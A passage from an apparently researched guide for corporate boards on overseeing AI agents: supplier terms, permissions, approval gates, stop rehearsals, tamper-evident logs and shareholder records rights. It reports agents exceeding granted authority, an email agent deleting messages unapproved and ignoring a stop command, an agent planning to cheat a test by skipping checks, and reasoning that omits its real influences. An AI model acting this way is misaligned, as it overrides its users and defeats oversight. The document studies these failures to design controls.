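In the NACD survey, about 40 of 146 respondents reported that their board had put AI into committee charters, but only nine reported metrics for management's reports on AI. At least 31 of those 40 boards had therefore made a committee responsible for AI without deciding which metrics it should see. Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026) found that boards that regularly discuss AI report higher returns from it, though companies already doing well from AI may simply have more to discuss.

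### What to secure from suppliers

A company that rents its agent needs the supplier's help to keep the mandate accurate. Many don't have enough of it. In IBM's October survey, 54% of executives admitted gaps in how their governance covered the AI used by suppliers and partners, and only 21% monitored that risk continuously. Evans and colleagues advise boards to check that contracts with AI suppliers include audit rights, notice of changes and clear terms on liability. For an agent that can cause serious harm, the company should try to obtain:

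- **Notice of model changes.** The supplier gives at least 30 days' notice and keeps the old version available while the company tests the new one. It can fix an urgent security flaw at once if it gives notice the same day.
- **Access to logs.** The company can retrieve a record of the agent's inputs, actions and model version within hours, in a form its staff can read, including after the contract ends. A bank that must report within four hours of classifying an incident as major can't wait a week.
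- **Help in an investigation.** The supplier names a contact, preserves evidence on request, explains what it knows about the failure, and lets the company pass the answers to regulators and courts.

If the seller rents the model from an AI laboratory, it can't promise notice that the laboratory doesn't give it. The company should ask what the laboratory has agreed to, since TSB's trouble began with assurances that rested on other suppliers' assurances. A promise of compensation is useful but doesn't replace any of this. Sharma, in *From systems of record to systems of trust*, argues that a named executive must answer for the consequences of what an agent does, whatever the contract says.

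Large suppliers will often refuse to change their standard terms, especially for small customers, but the company can make up for some of what those terms lack. If the agent reaches customer records and payments only through the company's own systems, the company can log every request itself. It can also run the same 50 old claims through the agent each morning and suspend the agent if the answers change. This test won't show why the model changed, but it gives the owner some warning.

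If those measures aren't enough, the company should narrow the mandate. It needs much less from the supplier if the agent drafts refund decisions for a clerk than if the agent sends money. If the supplier of an agent that rejects loan applications won't provide logs, the company should normally drop the purchase unless it can record enough itself. Whoever decides to go ahead anyway should record what the supplier refused, what the company did about it and why the remaining risk was acceptable.

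### How ownership and limits break down

Permissions tend to accumulate through reasonable requests. In April the retailer's marketing team asks for the refund agent to send discount codes with its apologies. In June the finance team lets it correct mistakes in order records. By July it can raise the amount a customer appears to have paid and then refund that amount, so the rule against refunding more than the customer paid no longer limits refunds. Each team approves its own small change, and nobody compares the agent's combined permissions with the mandate.

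Elsayed and Jones found that an agent usually inherits the permissions of the employee who made it. One of their interviewees, who works in healthcare, described how a colleague cleared to see patient records could create an agent and share it with someone without clearance, who could then use it to get at the records. Giving each agent its own identity, with only the access its mandate lists, prevents this.

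A reorganisation can unintentionally create shared ownership. For example, the register might now list both the refunds manager and the new head of online sales. Both receive the results of the daily sample, but each assumes the other reads them.

Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that an agent goes on following its instructions even when whoever wrote them is no longer around. The human resources department should check the register whenever someone resigns or changes jobs, and any agent that person owned should stop if nobody has taken it over. If Joanna Pike resigns in May and nobody checks, the supplier's 30 days' notice of a new model will go to her old email address. Nobody will test the new version, and the rule that stops the agent when the model changes won't work, because it relies on someone at the retailer reading the notice. When the agent starts overpaying in July, the supplier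 will have a dated email proving that it gave the promised warning.

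## Choosing controls and testing whether they work

A mandate needs controls to enforce it, because agents don't always stay within their limits. In October 2026, researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found that agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of test runs, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026).

Companies have six main controls to choose from, and each leaves different evidence.

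| Control | How it works | What it can prove afterwards | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | The agent's login opens only the systems in its mandate | Which records the agent could not have read or changed | Staff add access one request at a time |
| Hard limits on value and rate | Software outside the agent rejects payments above a cap, or actions beyond a set number an hour | The largest loss that was possible | Many small errors stay within the limit |
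| Approval gate | The agent waits until a person authorises the action | Who authorised the action, and what they saw | The person approves without reading |
| Monitoring with alarms | Software compares the agent's behaviour with set bounds and alerts someone | When the company could have known, and how fast it reacted | Alerts go to an inbox that nobody checks |
| Stop control | A person or an automatic rule halts the agent and withdraws its access | How quickly the company could end the harm, if it has rehearsed | The agent still has a working login somewhere |
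| Reversal | Staff or software undo what the agent did | How much of the harm the company repaired | Nobody can unsend a patient's test results |

Permissions and hard limits work even if nobody notices a problem, but an approval gate works only if the approver is paying attention. Alarms, stop controls and reversal are usually used after the agent has acted, so they offer little protection against a single irreversible mistake. A company can sometimes make an action reversible by delaying it. If an agent's payments leave the bank an hour after it orders them, staff have an hour to cancel.

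*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a way to combine these controls. Software first blocks anything on a list of forbidden actions, then lets through anything on a list of low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. The lists depend on how much damage a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. In *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) propose adding an AI model to judge cases that fixed rules can't settle. They illustrate the idea with an email agent but haven't tested it.

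### Good design and operating effectiveness

A control is well designed if it would prevent or catch the harm when it works as intended. It operates effectively if it worked in practice over a period. A cap on refunds is badly designed if the agent can get round it by splitting a claim. Even a well-designed cap is ineffective if an engineer switched it off during an upgrade and forgot to switch it back on.

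A control's design and its operation need different tests. To check the design, someone lists the ways the agent could cause harm and asks which control would stop each one. To check operation, someone tries to exceed the limit. If the retailer's records show no rejected refunds for six months, either the agent never attempted one above £200 or the cap wasn't working. An engineer can test the cap by attempting a £201 refund every month, and keep the rejection notices as evidence that it worked.

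Walker and Fallon Smith have seen companies document human oversight that looks credible but fails completely in operation. They suggest boards ask when a control's measurements last showed a problem and how the company found out.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker whose trades made up about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, faulty software made it buy and sell billions of dollars' worth of shares by mistake. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US securities regulator, the SEC, explains how this happened.

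The software, called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that told Power Peg to stop once it had filled an order, and didn't test the function again. In late July 2012 Knight installed new SMARS code, which reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check.

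When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders continuously. Over about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million. The loss nearly bankrupted the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

Staff could have caught the fault before trading began. From 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them.

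Senior staff noticed large positions building up in one account at the opening. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't linked it to anything that could block an order. Technicians then tried to fix SMARS while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

The SEC's market access rule requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to limit the risks of their access to the markets. In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The table lists the main controls that the SEC found missing or inadequate, with equivalents for a company that runs an AI agent.

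| What Knight lacked | What happened without it | Equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| A comparison of orders leaving SMARS with orders entering it | Millions of orders went out to fill 212 | Compare refunds paid with valid claims received |
| A firm-wide limit that blocked orders automatically | Trading continued far beyond the account's $2 million limit | A payment system that rejects everything above the daily limit |
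| A second check on new code | One server kept the old code | Another engineer confirms that every copy of the agent runs the same version |
| Alarms linked to its monitoring | Nobody acted on the emails, and the risk screen didn't display the limits | An alert that names the limit and reaches someone who can stop the agent |
| Guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system | Technicians made the fault worse | A written rule to stop the agent first and diagnose it later |
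| A review of what could go wrong | Nobody considered a fault in SMARS | Ask what would happen if each part of the agent failed |

Knight had reviewed its controls when the rule took effect in 2011. Compliance staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they functioned as intended. They neglected the design of the controls, so they didn't notice that an important one was missing. Knight already had technology elsewhere in the firm that could automatically shut down certain trading strategies. Daniel Hawke, an SEC enforcement official, said brokers must ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned (SEC, 2013).

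Knight had an earlier chance to find the gap after a smaller accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live price quotes. The mistake cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

The rule also requires the chief executive to certify each year that the controls comply. In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed a statement that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error and that the chief executive believed the certificate covered the controls themselves, but it still found a violation. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar error. Better wording wouldn't have helped much, because the chief executive would then have certified inadequate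 controls. An executive who has to sign for an agent's controls should ask what the people below them tested and what they left out.

### How much can people review?

Suppose an energy supplier has an agent that answers customers, sets up payment plans and credits accounts. The agent takes 12,000 actions a day and sends 5% of them, or 600, to staff for approval. A proper check takes four minutes, so the supplier needs 40 hours of review a day. Its three reviewers can each spend six hours a day on the task, for a total of 18 hours, or 1.8 minutes per case.

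If the reviewers keep to four minutes per case, they will finish 270 cases a day and leave 330 waiting. By the end of a five-day week, 1,650 customers will be in the queue. The supplier could hire four more reviewers or send only 270 actions a day for approval. If it does neither, the reviewers will probably speed up, and the records will still show that a person approved all 600.

Directors can do this arithmetic without knowing how the agent works. Walker and Fallon Smith suggest that they ask how many decisions the agent makes each day, how many a person reviews, and what happens when there are more decisions than people can review.

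### How people approve agents' actions in practice

Most of the evidence comes from software developers, who were among the first to use agents at scale. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI developer Anthropic, can ask its user's permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

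Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers used the agent. It replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so people may do better when their own files are at risk. Anthropic also had a reason to welcome the result, since it was making the automated check the default.

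Scrutiny also seems to fade over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents in 2025. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second half. They also wrote 22% fewer comments per review in their last tenth of reviews than in their first. Their approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so they weren't becoming more lenient about everything. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the change. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also found rising approval for agents' code, but reviewers' comments were too short for many measures of wording to detect any drop in effort. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and auditing anyone with a long run of approvals.

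Developers who review an agent's code carefully can still approve its actions without close review. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about how closely they checked an agent's code and actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, so warning staff about incidents may not be enough.

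Some requests don't give reviewers enough information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31, the request didn't explain what the command would do to their files. A reviewer at the energy supplier would have a similar problem if the screen said only "credit £60 to account 4471". *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. The reviewer might need to know that the agent has already credited the same account four times that week.

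Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is more hopeful. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions' experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they had switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in, and it argues against rules that require approval of every action. This kind of oversight works best where someone is watching and can easily test the result, as programmers can, but there may be nobody to interrupt an agent that credits accounts overnight.

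The same study estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible. If that held for the energy supplier, 96 of its 12,000 daily actions would be irreversible, and three reviewers could spend about 11 minutes on each. Anthropic's own model made the estimate, and nearly half the actions it classified were in software engineering, so the supplier would need to count its own irreversible actions.

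The supplier could also measure its reviewers as Anthropic measured its testers. Each week, it could add 20 requests that staff should refuse to the review queue, making sure that approving them has no effect. If staff refuse 12 of them, the supplier can roughly estimate that its gate catches 60% of such mistakes. Most companies would dislike showing a regulator that figure, but it's much better evidence than a list of approvals.

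### What a clean sample can prove

The other 11,400 actions go ahead without approval, so the supplier needs to check a sample of them. Suppose it picks 300 actions at random and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of picking 300 correct actions would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The supplier can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than about 1%. A 1% error rate over all 12,000 actions would still mean 120 errors a day.

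If a sample contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is approximately three divided by the sample size. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, or 12 errors a day, the supplier would have to check about 3,000 actions without finding an error. At four minutes each, that would take 200 hours. If the supplier found one error among 300 actions, the limit would rise to about 1.6%, or roughly 190 errors a day.

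This calculation assumes that the checkers notice every error. If they notice only half, a clean sample of 300 is consistent with an error rate of up to about 2%. The checkers should therefore also get some planted mistakes.

A random sample can easily miss a problem that affects a small group. Suppose 240 of the agent's daily actions concern customers who have recently been bereaved, and it gets a tenth of those wrong. That makes 24 errors a day, or 0.2% of all actions. A random sample of 300 actions has a 55% chance of containing none of them. If the supplier instead checked 50 actions from that group, it would almost certainly find at least one. The supplier should sample separately wherever mistakes would do the most harm.

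### Rehearsing a stop

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to delete and to wait for her approval. SmarterArticles reports that in February 2026 the agent started deleting emails without asking. Yue told it to stop from her phone, but it carried on until she ran to her computer. The same setup had worked for weeks on a smaller test inbox. A stop control shouldn't depend on the agent following instructions, so it should work from outside the agent by cutting off its logins and connections.

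A company can rehearse on a copy of the agent first, then on the live one at a quiet time with staff ready to take over its work. The company should decide beforehand what counts as success, such as the agent taking its last action within five minutes of the alarm. The staff on duty shouldn't know when the alarm will come. The table is an invented record of a rehearsal at the energy supplier, whose agent takes about eight actions a minute.

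| Time | Event | Actions since the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 22:00 | The risk team triggers a test alarm | 0 |
| 22:07 | The duty manager opens the alert | 58 |
| 22:09 | She uses the stop control, and the agent accepts no new tasks | 75 |
| 22:12 | The agent completes the last task in its queue | 96 |
| 22:15 | An engineer tries all the agent's logins and finds that one can still send emails | 96 |
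| 22:31 | The engineer disables that login | 96 |

Stopping the agent took twelve minutes against a target of five. Most of the delay came before anyone opened the alert, so a faster stop button would have made little difference. The supplier could send the alert by phone call, or have software stop the agent automatically when it breaks a limit. The supplier also has to cancel queued tasks and make sure the stop control covers every login.

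The record should include the agent's version, the people who took part, each fault, and who will fix it and by when. The supplier should then repeat the rehearsal to check that the faults have been fixed. The supplier should also practise restarting the agent and doing the most urgent work by hand, because a manager may otherwise hesitate to stop an agent that thousands of customers rely on.

### Software limits and human judgement

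Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that agents act faster than human overseers can intercept them. If so, only controls built into software can keep up as companies use more agents. Anthropic's experiment supports this view. Its automated check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. Requiring approval from both the check and the testers would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

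But people did better in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent that sometimes did things they hadn't asked for. People who approved each action let through about 40% of the unrequested ones. An automated reviewer did no better, letting through about 46%. Automated checks may be better at detecting destructive commands than at inferring what a particular person wanted.

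A third group in Yan's study could set rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the unwanted actions when asked. Software limits don't help if nobody is willing to set them, so the mandate has to specify them before the agent starts work.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) blames the design of agents for much of the failure of human oversight, and warns that long use of automation erodes the skills overseers need. It argues that developers and deployers should treat overseers' needs as seriously as the agent's capability. There is some evidence that people judge better when the decision means something to them. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of its permission requests but 39% of the plans it proposes.

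Software also enforces only the limits that someone thought of. SMARS had a limit on price, but no check to detect that a few hundred orders had become millions. People have to decide what to limit, investigate odd results and judge cases that the rules don't cover.

Only software can enforce limits on routine actions at scale. A company with 12,000 of them a day should let software enforce the limits on every one and save its reviewers for the few actions that could do serious or irreversible harm. Anthropic still advises users to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and its figures suggest they should do this before answering 50 other requests.

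## Keeping records from which a decision can be reconstructed

Tests of an agent's controls show what it could have done, but an investigator needs the action log to find out what it did in a particular case. This log is an automatic record of the agent's inputs, tool calls, outputs and approvals, with times and versions. Directors will rarely read it. Evidence of what they knew and decided comes from the board record, which consists of the papers, minutes and follow-up notes of their meetings.

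### What an action log should contain

The table shows how the online retailer from the earlier example, whose agent can pay refunds of up to £200, might log one payment. The entry is invented, and a real one would include the full text of each item.

| Field | Entry | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 June 2027, 02:13:07 | To match the entry with the payment company's records |
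| Agent and mandate | Refund agent, copy 2; mandate version 1 | To check what the agent was allowed to do that night |
| Model and prompt (the retailer's standing instructions) | Model dated 9 February 2027; prompt version 6 | To look for recent changes |
| Input | "My coat never arrived", order 77120 | To see what set off the action |
| Retrieved data | Delivery record: left with a neighbour on 2 June. Refund policy, version 8 | To see what information the agent had |
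| Tool call and result | Refund £84 to the card used for the order; accepted | To separate what the agent attempted from what happened |
| Approval | None required | To find out whether a person authorised the payment |
| Stated reason | "Parcel not received, so a refund is due" | As a lead to test |
| Outcome | £84 paid; email sent to the customer at 02:13:19 | To measure the harm and repair it |

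An investigator can tell from this entry that the agent had the delivery record before it paid, that the payment was within its limit and that no employee approved it. The entry also shows that the agent mistakenly retrieved version 8 of the retailer's refund policy, which let it pay claims about parcels left with neighbours. The retailer had replaced that version on 1 June with version 9, which sends those claims to staff.

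The entry doesn't explain why the agent's search returned an old policy. Perhaps someone uploaded version 9 without removing version 8. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends keeping a change log for each new version of the model and the software around it. It also recommends logging the inputs and outputs of every component, because the fault may lie outside the model. The paper describes a support agent that gives generic advice whenever it can't reach a customer's order history. Someone who saw only the advice would blame the model, but a log of the failed request would point to the database connection.

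Cheng and colleagues would also record each time an agent starts, stops or passes a case to a person. Without those entries, the retailer couldn't tell a night with no cases from one when the agent wasn't running.

### Why replaying the case may fail

The investigator might want to know whether the agent would have sent the coat claim to staff if it had read version 9. They could test this by running the claim again with the new policy, but Ezell and colleagues point out that a faithful reconstruction may require the same model version and surrounding software. If the supplier has retired the model, the retailer can't run that test.

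Corporate Board Member's *When The Audit Trail Is Only An Algorithm* (2026), by a former deputy chief auditor of IBM, explains that traditional audits assume an auditor can retrace a decision. But the same AI model can produce a different output on each run while working as designed. Suppose the agent mishandles a certain claim 3% of the time. The chance that it gets the claim right in all 20 replays is 0.97 to the power of 20, or about 54%, so the retailer would more likely than not fail to reproduce the error.

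The data also change. By July a driver may have corrected the delivery record, and a log with only a link to "the refund policy" would lead to version 9 and hide the mistake. The retailer therefore has to store what the agent read and did, as well as the customer's request.

Replays are more useful in bulk. The retailer could run 100 claims about neighbours with each version of the policy. If the agent paid 96 of them under version 8 and 2 under version 9, version 8 would very probably be the cause.

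### Why the agent's explanation isn't proof

The agent's stated reason for refunding the coat doesn't mention the neighbour. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but this reasoning can leave out things that influenced them. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. They picked out the cases where a hint had changed the model's answer and checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

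Young ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, so some models' reasoning is much more informative than others'. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. A company that logs only the final answer may therefore lose most of the useful evidence. Some suppliers don't release the full reasoning, so this is worth checking before buying.

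Researchers disagree about what these figures mean. Young notes that three ways of scoring the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent whose reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on a test by skipping some of the checks. An investigator should take such an admission seriously, but reasoning that doesn't mention a bad motive or a wrong document is weak evidence that there wasn't one.

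### Detecting altered and missing entries

After an expensive mistake, someone at the company may be tempted to edit the log. A chain of hashes can expose such an edit. A hash is a short code that software calculates from data. Changing one character of the data gives a completely different hash, and finding other data with the same hash is meant to be practically impossible.

*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, calculates each hash from the entry's contents, its number and the previous entry's hash:

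hash of entry 501 = H(hash of entry 500, 501, contents of entry 501)

Suppose a manager edits entry 500 so that a £190 refund looks like £19. The entry no longer matches its own hash. If the manager recalculates that hash, the new one won't match the copy in entry 501, so the manager also has to change entry 501 and recalculate its hash, and then do the same for every later entry.

Someone with full access to the log could do all this in seconds. The company therefore has to send the latest hash regularly to a place that person can't change, such as an auditor's system or an outside timestamping service. If it sends the hash only at midnight, that person has until then to hide a mistake made in the morning. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that even a log that accepts only new entries still requires outsiders to trust whoever runs it.

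The agent, its owner and the engineers who maintain it shouldn't be able to edit or delete log entries. The log's administrator will need wider access but shouldn't control the outside copy of the hashes.

A hash chain can't reveal an event that nobody logged. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that the company running the agent and the provider of each tool could both keep logs. The retailer could compare its log with the payment company's list of refunds every morning. If the list contains 341 refunds and the log contains 340, someone needs to trace the refund missing from the log.

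### What the board should receive

Directors can't oversee an agent by reading thousands of log entries. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that a log doesn't hold a company to account by itself, but someone can use it as evidence to do so. They examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Records of what an agent did were clearly visible in 37, but ways to recover from a wrong action were clearly visible in only two. The researchers chose the documents for their detail, and companies may have unpublished recovery measures.

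They recommend giving developers, auditors, users and people affected by an action different views of the same record, linked by one action number. A board report can work the same way. The directors get a summary, and an internal auditor can trace any figure in it back to the log. This is part of an invented report on the retailer's agents for April to June 2027.

| Item | Report to the risk committee |
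|---|---|
| Incidents | From 1 to 7 June the refund agent used an old policy and wrongly paid 36 of about 2,000 claims, costing £1,260. The daily sample caught the problem and the agent stopped |
| Near misses | On 19 June a clerk blocked a reply telling a customer that a recalled heater was safe. The product-advice agent had read an old recall list |
| Breaches of limits | None. The payment system rejected 14 attempts to refund more than £200 |
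| Overdue fixes | One. The technology chief was to stop agents from reading outdated documents by 30 April, after a similar mistake in February |
| Test results | The payment system rejected all three test refunds of £201. A rehearsed stop took eight minutes against a target of five; staff will repeat it in August |

The refund error cost little, so a report that ranked incidents by money lost might leave it out. But the same fault nearly led a customer to use a dangerous heater, and the technology chief had already missed the deadline for fixing it. Whoever writes the report should group incidents and near misses by cause so that directors can see the connection.

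The line about limits is also worth asking about. The payment system worked, but the agent tried 14 times to pay large claims that it should have passed to staff under its mandate.

### Minutes that show challenge

Coleman, King and Janvier (2026), in *Operational AI Washing*, compare two ways of minuting a discussion about AI. The first records that the technology chief gave an update and that the board took no action. They say minutes like this would give directors no protection against a Caremark claim. The second records that directors asked about a backlog of unchecked models, wanted written answers within 30 days and set a date to return to the subject.

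The retailer's committee could record its discussion in a few sentences:

> The committee received the April to June report on AI agents. Directors asked why the fix due on 30 April was late, and whether an agent could give unsafe advice in the meantime. The technology chief said the search tool could not yet exclude old documents. The committee decided that staff must approve every answer about a recalled product from today. It asked internal audit to test the fix by 31 August.

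A useful minute gives the question, the substance of the answer, what the committee decided and when it will follow up. It leaves out who asked each question, the jokes and the theories that turned out to be wrong, because directors who expect a lawyer to quote every remark in court may stop thinking out loud. But minutes that contain only decisions don't show whether anyone questioned the technology chief.

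Minutes can also make a committee's oversight look better than it was. If the log shows that staff never started approving the answers about recalled products, the minute would prove only that the committee gave an instruction and didn't follow it up.

### Following a warning until it closes

The near miss with the heater is a red flag, so the company should record it in a register with the date, an owner, the temporary limits on the agent, a deadline and the evidence that would justify closing the entry. If the owner misses the deadline, the committee should hear why before anyone sets a new one. Coleman and colleagues advise boards to put in writing which findings a committee must refer to the full board, and to set that threshold lower for AI than for other operational risks.

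Suppose the technology chief reports on 12 August that the fix is in place. Internal audit asks the product-advice agent 300 questions about recalled goods, and four answers rely on old lists, so the warning stays open. After a second repair, the agent answers 600 questions without relying on an old list, so audit can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.5%. The committee closes the warning in September but keeps staff approval for products that could injure someone, because it decides that one wrong answer in 200 would still be too many for those products.

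The entries in this register would help the directors more than a letter from the technology chief assuring them that everything was fixed. Boeing's directors likewise benefited in the door-plug case from papers showing managers investigating and retraining.

### Why the date of a record matters

If an AI agent harms a customer in October, everyone who attended the July meeting will know what they should have asked, and some will sincerely remember asking it even if they didn't. Minutes written in July are more convincing than these memories because their author didn't know which agent would cause harm or which question would matter. Coleman and colleagues similarly contrast an assessment made in real time with a reconstruction the company assembles after a complaint.

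The advantage disappears if the company secretary finishes the July minutes in October. Boards often approve minutes at their next meeting, so the company should keep the date of the first draft and mark later corrections. It should do the same for the action log. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that software digitally sign each entry when creating it.

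A record made at the time of an event can still be false. A manager who expects trouble can write a misleading memo, and an agent can log a false reason within a second of acting. So an investigator should compare each record with records from other people or systems.

### What shareholders can inspect in Delaware

Good records also help the company's opponents. A shareholder could use the overdue fix in the retailer's report as evidence that directors ignored a warning. Coleman and colleagues describe the board record as the main evidence for both the claimant's case and the company's defence.

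In Delaware, shareholders can often get these records before they sue. Section 220 of the state's corporation law lets them inspect company books and records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. They need only show a "credible basis" for suspicion, the lowest burden of proof in Delaware law. A&O Shearman's *Del. Supreme Court Expands Section 220 Evidence Rules* (2026) reports that the state's highest court allowed shareholders to support a demand with sufficiently reliable hearsay. A careful newspaper article about an AI agent's mistakes might therefore be enough.

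In March 2025, Delaware narrowed the records shareholders can inspect. The Delaware Code now lists nine kinds of books and records, including the minutes of the board and its committees and materials that directors received in connection with their actions. A shareholder's request must describe its purpose and the records "with reasonable particularity". Emails aren't on the list, and an action log normally wouldn't be either, unless the company gave it to the board.

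There are two ways to get more:

- **Missing formal records.** If the company has no minutes, for example, the court can order it to produce their "functional equivalent". Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets Senate Bill 21's Amended Books and Records* explains that this means documents containing substantially the same information. Emails between directors might qualify.
- **Compelling need.** The shareholder can ask for other specific records by showing a compelling need and proving, with clear and convincing evidence, that the records are necessary and essential to the purpose.

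In August 2026, a court official applied these rules to the software company Dayforce, which a private equity firm had agreed to buy for $12.3 billion. Mitchell (2026), in *Post-Trial Final Report*, found a credible basis to investigate, partly because the board had held private sessions without separate minutes and its minutes seemed to differ from what the company told shareholders. But Mitchell refused to order the release of informal messages about the chief executive's future job, because the shareholders already had formal papers on the subject and hadn't shown that they needed the messages.

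A company can fare worse if it refuses to take part. The events company Unation rejected a request from its former chief executive and then failed to defend the case. Wright (2025), in *Report Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Default Judgment*, ordered Unation to give him nearly everything he had asked for.

Holmes, Crough and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands*, advise companies to keep detailed minutes made at the time and attach the main board papers, which weakens a shareholder's argument for also seeing emails. The company can also require that the records it hands over count as part of any later complaint, so that a judge can read the whole July minute, including the restriction on recall advice, and not just the sentence about the late fix. Although this advice comes from lawyers who defend companies, it gives boards a reason to write more down.

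The amendment could also tempt managers to leave bad news out of board papers and discuss it by email. That would be risky, because Section 220 doesn't limit what a shareholder can seek once a lawsuit is under way and doesn't bind regulators. If the emails came out, they would show that managers knew about the problem and kept it from the board.

### What legal privilege protects

Legal privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications in which it seeks or receives legal advice from its lawyers. In many countries it also covers some documents prepared for a lawsuit. It doesn't protect the underlying facts. A lawyer's letter to the retailer about its liability for the heater advice is probably privileged, but the log of what the agent told customers isn't, even if the retailer emails it to the lawyer.

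Marking every board paper "privileged" may not protect them all. Even if it does, a company that wants to use a paper to prove its directors were careful usually has to give up the privilege, sometimes for related documents too. It's better to put facts, tests and decisions in the ordinary report and legal advice in a separate one. Shareholders can sometimes see even that advice. In a 2014 case about Walmart, Delaware's Supreme Court let shareholders inspect some privileged documents because they had shown good cause.

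### How long to keep the records

A refund log contains customers' names, addresses and complaints, and perhaps details about an illness or a death in the family. Data protection law limits how long the company can keep this information, but legal claims may arrive years later. Ezell and colleagues suggest storing complete logs for an initial period and extending that period for incidents that need investigation. They would set a longer initial period for agents that make purchases or help with financial decisions.

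A company shouldn't rely on its AI supplier's copy of the records. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, with exceptions such as suspected misuse, and that some customers had agreements under which it stored nothing.

A company can delete personal data without breaking the hash chain. The *aiAuthZ* design encrypts the sensitive text and uses a hash of the contents, rather than the encrypted copy, in the hash calculation. After erasing the text, the company could still verify the chain and prove that the agent paid £84 on 4 June, but not what the customer wrote. The hash may still count as personal data, since someone could guess a short piece of text, such as a name, and check whether its hash matches.

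The retailer might keep the full text of ordinary refund claims for a year. It could keep the amounts, times, versions and approvals for six years, the usual time limit in England for suing over a breach of contract. It would keep everything about a disputed claim until the dispute ends.

### The case for keeping less

Some companies would rather record much less. A hacker could steal any stored message, or an opponent could quote it. Detailed logs also let managers watch the employees who work alongside an agent, and Shi and DiFranzo cite research showing that record-keeping for accountability can raise surveillance concerns and provoke resistance. Storing a warning without ever reading it also creates a legal risk, because the record is evidence that the company could have known.

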